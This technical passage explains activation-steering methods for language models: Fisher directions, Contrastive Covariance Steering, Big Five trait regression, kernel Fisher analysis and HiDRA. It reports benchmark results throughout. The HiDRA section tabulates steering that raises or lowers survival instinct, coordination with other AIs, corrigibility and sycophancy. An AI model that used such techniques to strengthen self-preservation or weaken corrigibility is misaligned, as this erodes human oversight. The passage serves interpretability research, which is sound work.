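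It's best to compute d′ on held-out pairs, along both δ and a regularised Fisher direction. Swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs and repeating the whole procedure shows what d′ to expect by chance. This check doesn't detect confounds such as an instruction that appears in every positive text, so the held-out set should also include texts with different wording or answer formats.

If held-out d′ is low along both directions, a linear probe can't detect the behaviour well at that layer and token position. Steering there is unlikely to work, so it makes more sense to change the layer, the token position or the contrastive sets than to raise α. The model may still represent the behaviour nonlinearly, or the sets may not capture it.

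If d′ is low along δ but high along the Fisher direction, the activations contain the class information but also vary a lot along δ for unrelated reasons. The Fisher direction is then useful as a probe or a gate. For the steering vector itself, one can try δ and a few directions computed with large ridge terms, since we can't tell from the gap between the two d′ values which will steer best.

High separation along δ on varied held-out texts is a good reason to run a steering test, but it can't replace one. A test of only 50 questions is enough to spot serious unreliability. If a third of all questions are anti-steerable, the measured share will usually fall between 20% and 46%. If steering fails despite good separation, Braun suggests tuning its settings, combining it with prompting, trying another steering method or fine-tuning the model.

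## Several personas, graded traits and nonlinear features

The two-class method requires a positive set and a negative set of texts that a single direction can separate. But researchers may have texts from several personas, or texts with scores rather than labels, and two classes may differ in ways that no single direction captures. Fisher's method extends to all three cases, but statisticians designed these extensions for classification, and most related steering methods still push activations along some version of the mean difference.

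### More than two classes

With K sets of texts, there is no single mean difference δ. Let μ_k be the mean of set k, p_k its share of all texts and m̄ the overall mean. The between-class matrix is then

S_B = Σ_k p_k (μ_k − m̄)(μ_k − m̄)ᵀ,

and Σ_W pools the deviations of all texts from their own set's mean. With these matrices, the generalised eigenproblem is the same as before:

S_B w = ρΣ_W w.

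With K classes, at most K − 1 eigenvalues ρ are above zero, which is why the two-class case had only one. The K deviations μ_k − m̄, weighted by p_k, add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. S_B maps every vector to a linear combination of these deviations, so its rank is also at most K − 1. Ten personas therefore give at most nine directions, regardless of the hidden state's dimension.

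Suppose there are three personas, a flatterer, a critic and a joker, with equally many texts. Their means differ in only two dimensions, where they lie at (3, −1), (−3, −1) and (0, 2), and Σ_W is the identity matrix. The overall mean is (0, 0) and S_B = diag(6, 2), so the two directions are the coordinate axes:

- (1, 0), with eigenvalue 6, separates the flatterer from the critic and gives the joker a score of zero.
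- (0, 1), with eigenvalue 2, separates the joker from the other two, which have the same score.

The push from the overall mean toward the flatterer is (3, −1), which combines both directions, so neither direction alone is enough. Adding 3 units of the first direction to a state at the joker's mean gives (3, 2), which has the flatterer's score on the first axis but still has the joker's score on the second. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, so the first direction could equally point toward the critic.

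The order of the directions depends on the spread within the sets. If the variance of the second coordinate were 0.25, the eigenvalues would be 6 and 8, and the joker's axis would come first. If all three means were equally far apart in whitened coordinates, the two eigenvalues would be equal. Every direction in the plane would then separate the personas equally well on average, and the software's choice of axes would be arbitrary.

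To find a direction for one persona, one can treat its texts as the positive set and the other personas' texts as the negative set. For the flatterer, the Fisher direction is then proportional to (1, −0.78), compared with (1, −0.33) for the displacement of its mean. The difference between the critic and the joker now counts as variation within the negative set, so the correction reduces the gap between their scores from 2 to 0.67. The result is a cleaner probe of flattery, but as with other probe directions, it may not steer the model well.

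### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Contrastive Covariance Steering, a method from October 2026, also computes one vector per persona or concept but filters the mean instead of inverting a covariance matrix. As *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes it, the method starts with μ_G, the unweighted average of the class means, and takes the displacement of the target class t from it:

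δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.

Next it computes how far the states of each class c scatter around this common centre. The result, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, includes both the covariance within the class and the displacement of its mean. The covariance contrast subtracts the average scatter of the other classes from that of the target:

A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other classes),

where r sets the weight of the penalty. The k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target's states lie far from the centre and those of the other classes don't. With these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix W, the steering vector is the projection

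v_t = WWᵀδ_t.

At one layer, the researchers add this vector to the hidden state, rescaled to a chosen fraction of the state's length.

According to the paper, its method differs from Fisher's in finding a separate subspace for each target rather than one for all classes. The formulas also differ in that Fisher's method reweights the axes by their variance, while the projection only keeps or removes parts of the displacement, and v_t can never point away from δ_t.

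Fisher's criterion also penalises variation among the target's own texts, whereas A_t rewards it. For the flatterer, with r = 1 and k = 1, the contrastive method gives a direction of about (1, −0.54), which lies between the plain displacement and the Fisher direction. Suppose, however, that a third coordinate has the same mean in all classes, but a variance of 9 among the flatterer's texts and 1 among the others. That axis would have the largest eigenvalue, so with k = 1 the contrastive method would keep it and discard the whole displacement. Fisher's method would give the axis no weight. A larger k avoids this, but if k equals the number of dimensions, the projection leaves the displacement unchanged.

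### The planted topic and AxBench

The researchers tested the filter by planting a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering methods can work open-ended concepts, such as fishing or islands, into answers to unrelated instructions. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built a second training set of the same size, with about 90% of its examples from one topic.

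The skewed topics lowered the score of the unprojected displacement δ_t from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so it had become largely a topic vector. Contrastive Covariance Steering scored 0.543, 88% of its score on balanced data, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction was only 0.071. It came close to the 0.583 achieved by using topic labels to remove the topic direction, but didn't need the labels.

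The test favours the method in one respect, because the penalty can remove a topic only if the other classes vary along it. If a topic appeared in all the target's texts and in no others, A_t would treat it as part of the concept, much as the Fisher correction amplifies confounds that never vary within a set.

The main comparison used 50 AxBench concepts with ten instructions each. A language model rated each answer for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The method beat the best of six other steering methods by 0.28 to 0.32 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the mean difference and 0.17 without steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher still, at about 1.0 in all three models.

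Most of the gain came from the projection, which raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 when applied to the ordinary mean difference and by 0.17 to 0.19 when applied to δ_t. The method also needs few other concepts. Increasing their number from 10 to 20 raised the average score only from 0.811 to 0.814, and the score fell with 50.

However, the lead depends on how much damage to the text is acceptable. The next table gives the average increase over the unsteered score when the fluency and relevance ratings must both reach a minimum. It includes only concepts for which every method met the minimum in every model.

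| Minimum rating | Concepts left | Mean difference | Best other method | Contrastive Covariance Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 143% | 198% | 404% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 129% | 182% | 368% |
| 1.4 | 45 | 67% | 128% | 193% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 67% | 138% | 184% |
| 1.6 | 11 | 48% | 87% | 91% |

The lead almost disappears at the strictest minimum, although only 11 concepts remain there. Twenty-three human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the language model judge, so the overall result doesn't seem to be specific to that judge.

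The scores also depend on tuning. The researchers chose k and r for each concept by cross-validation, and the chosen r ranged from 0, which removes the penalty, to 300. Using k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept lowered the scores by 0.14 to 0.19. For every method, the researchers also picked the steering strength that scored best on the evaluation prompts. The results support filtering the mean difference, but they don't show whether filtering works better than a well-chosen ridge term, because none of the six competing methods was a Fisher direction.

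### Traits measured on a scale

Personality traits vary by degree, and dividing texts into a high and a low set discards the differences within each set. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used trait scores directly for the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, from Hamlet to Tony Soprano. The answers gave each character a score on every trait, and the short explanations that came with them served as a description of the character. The researchers then gave the model each description together with ten ordinary questions and recorded the hidden states. For each trait and layer, they fitted

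s = wᵀh + b

by least squares, where s is the trait score, and used w as the direction.

Least squares with two labels gives the Fisher direction, and the general solution has the same form. If Σ_h is the total covariance of the hidden states, then

w = Σ_h⁻¹c, with c = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − m̄).

For graded scores, the vector c replaces the mean difference δ. It is the sum of the states, each weighted by its score minus the average score s̄, so high-scoring states are added and low-scoring ones are subtracted. If there are only two scores, c is a multiple of δ. The vector c is still the pattern that corresponds to the filter w when scores are graded, so the arguments for steering along δ instead of w also apply to c.

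But to cancel individual differences, Frising and Balcells averaged the states of all characters with the same trait score before fitting the regression. This removes the variation among characters with equal scores, which the Fisher correction uses.

With two scores, for example, averaging leaves only the two class means, and infinitely many vectors w predict both scores perfectly. Regression software usually returns the shortest of them, which is parallel to δ. In the worked example with δ = (2, 1) and Σ_W = diag(4, 0.25), regression on the individual states gives the Fisher direction (0.5, 4), but regression on the averages gives (2, 1), both up to length.

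The Big Five study is close to this case. Ten questionnaire items rated from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different scores per trait, and the model's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions. Even with separate averages for each of the ten questions, there would be at most 410 points, so many different solutions fit perfectly. If the averages lie roughly on a straight line, the shortest solution points roughly along that line, which makes it closer to a graded mean difference than to a Fisher direction.

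Frising and Balcells found that averaging stabilised the regression and gave the same directions across different prompts. One likely reason is that the 4,060 individual states are also fewer than the dimensions, so fitting them without a penalty would cause the same problems as a ridge term near zero. The drawback of averaging is that every score counts equally in the fit, even if only one or two characters have it. A ridge regression on the individual states would instead keep the information about their spread.

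### Probing and steering the Big Five

Frising and Balcells tested the directions as probes on adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. The directions came from descriptions of characters, but scores along them still separated the two groups of adjectives cleanly, with the best separation in the middle and late layers. The directions for different traits overlapped little.

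Steering was less successful. The researchers gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to choose the five that fit it best. When they added the extraversion direction computed from states averaged over the prompt, the choices shifted steadily from one group to the other as α rose. When α was above 0.4 or below −0.4, the model wrote gibberish.

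The direction computed from the last token of the prompt didn't steer reliably, although the successful adjective test used last-token directions. This is another case in which directions worked well as probes but not for steering. Directions of maximum variance, computed without the trait scores, didn't steer reliably either.

Steering had no observable effect at any strength when the prompt also described an extraverted character. In open-ended answers the effect was faint at best, though Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the outputs because they had no numerical measure for this test. A customer-service scenario may give the model little chance to show personality, or the direction may be too weak. They didn't compare the regression directions with the difference between high and low scorers, so the study doesn't show whether using the full scale improves steering.

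### Kernel Fisher analysis

A weighted sum of coordinates cannot separate classes that differ only in spread, as in the earlier example of a coordinate with mean zero in both classes and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The square of that coordinate averages 1 in one class and 9 in the other, and Fisher's method can use this difference if the square is added as a second feature.

Kernel Fisher analysis applies this idea to very large sets of features. Let φ(h) be the vector of features computed from h. The best direction in the feature space is a weighted sum of the training texts' feature vectors, Σᵢ aᵢφ(hᵢ), so the score of a new state h is

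Σᵢ aᵢ k(hᵢ, h), where k(hᵢ, h) = φ(hᵢ)ᵀφ(h).

The function k is the kernel, and for many choices of φ one can compute it without ever writing out the features. This leaves n weights to find, one per training text. They come from

a ∝ (N + λI)⁻¹(M₊ − M₋),

where the i-th entry of M₊ is the average kernel value between text i and the positive texts, M₋ is the same for the negative texts, and the n × n matrix N describes the variation within the classes. The formula has the same structure as (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ.

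The result is a curved boundary between the classes, which can serve as a probe or a gate but doesn't directly show how to change the hidden state. In the example with a squared coordinate, the state x = 1 has the features (x, x²) = (1, 1). Adding 3 to the second feature gives (1, 4), which no value of x can produce. A steering method that works in a feature space therefore needs a way to map the changed features to a real hidden state.

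### HiDRA

HiDRA, which Pham and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses features that one can convert back. It multiplies the hidden state by a fixed random matrix R with more rows than columns, typically 8,192 or 16,384 rows, and applies a function called LeakyReLU to each entry of the result. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1. Writing σ for this function, HiDRA replaces the hidden state by

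R⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Rh) + αδ_φ),

where δ_φ is the difference between the class means of σ(Rh), σ⁻¹ undoes the LeakyReLU, and R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of R, which maps the result back to the original number of dimensions.

The random matrix alone would change nothing. Without the LeakyReLU, the formula reduces to h + αδ, ordinary steering with the mean difference. The LeakyReLU matters because one can write it as

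σ(t) = ((1 + s)/2) t + ((1 − s)/2) |t|,

and the average of |t| depends on how widely t varies. With a slope of 0.7, the coordinate with standard deviations of 1 and 3 has class means of 0.12 and 0.36 after the LeakyReLU, instead of zero in both classes. HiDRA can therefore turn a difference in spread into a mean difference. Its push also depends on the current state, because undoing the LeakyReLU divides negative entries by s.

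Pham and colleagues justify the lifted space with a regularised Fisher ratio,

δᵀ(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ,

which equals J_max when λ is zero. They prove that the lifted ratio is at least as large as the original one if the additional features are uncorrelated, within the classes, with the linear ones. But this only borrows Fisher's criterion to compare the two spaces, since the push itself is the mean difference δ_φ. Contrastive Covariance Steering doesn't push along the Fisher direction either, and its subtraction only resembles Fisher's ratio. The Big Five study does use regression weights as a push, but averaging removes most of what would make them a Fisher direction. Only DynaSteer's clusters use Fisher directions themselves.

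### HiDRA's truthfulness and multiple-choice results

For truthfulness, Pham and colleagues used 81 TruthfulQA questions, half of them to compute the directions. The baseline was Mean-AcT, which shifts the hidden states by mean differences in the original space. The main score is the share of true answers times the share of informative ones. The table gives the results for steering at every token.

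| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | True × informative | 38.5% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | True | 70.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | True × informative | 34.9% | 37.1% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | True | 45.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% |

In Gemma, steering made fewer answers true, and the main score rose only because more answers were informative. HiDRA leads Mean-AcT by about two points in both models. With about 40 test questions, a single answer changes the share of true answers by 2.5 points, so these results are weak evidence for the lifted space.

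The multiple-choice tests, run on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, followed the design of contrastive activation addition, with 50 questions per behaviour. The next table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For each direction of steering, Pham and colleagues report the result from the better of two strengths.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Lowered by mean difference | Lowered by HiDRA | Raised by mean difference | Raised by HiDRA |
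|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Myopic reward | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

HiDRA did better than the mean difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and better in all 12 than a method that steers in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder. Its advantage was larger for suppressing a behaviour than for strengthening one. In strengthening, it gained at most 0.05 and did 0.15 worse on myopic reward. When a system prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, HiDRA again suppressed it at least as well as the mean difference, but strengthened it less well in 4 of 12 cases.

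The larger gains in suppression may partly reflect larger changes to the hidden state, because the same α doesn't guarantee that the two methods move it equally far. Results for hallucination were also inconsistent at other lifted dimensions. With 4,096 rows in R, negative steering lowered the probability from 0.29 to 0.00, but positive steering also lowered it, to 0.05, which suggests that steering disrupted the answers instead of controlling the behaviour. With 8,192 rows, positive steering raised the probability to 0.42.

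With λ = 0.01, the lifted space had a higher Fisher ratio for only three of these six behaviours: hallucination, survival instinct and sycophancy. The ratio for corrigibility fell from 2,867 to 2,076, yet HiDRA steered corrigibility better in both directions than the mean difference did. Pham and colleagues conclude that gains in the ratio are partly associated with better steering but don't determine it.

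With 360 contrastive pairs and thousands of dimensions, the Fisher ratio mostly reflects the shortage of texts and the choice of λ, and is a poor guide to how well new texts would separate. For coordination with other AIs, the ratio in the original space rose almost tenfold, from 2,469 to 23,600, when λ fell from 0.01 to 0.001, and almost tenfold again at 0.0001. This happens when most of δ lies outside the span of the within-class deviations, because the ratio is then roughly the squared length of the part outside the span divided by λ.
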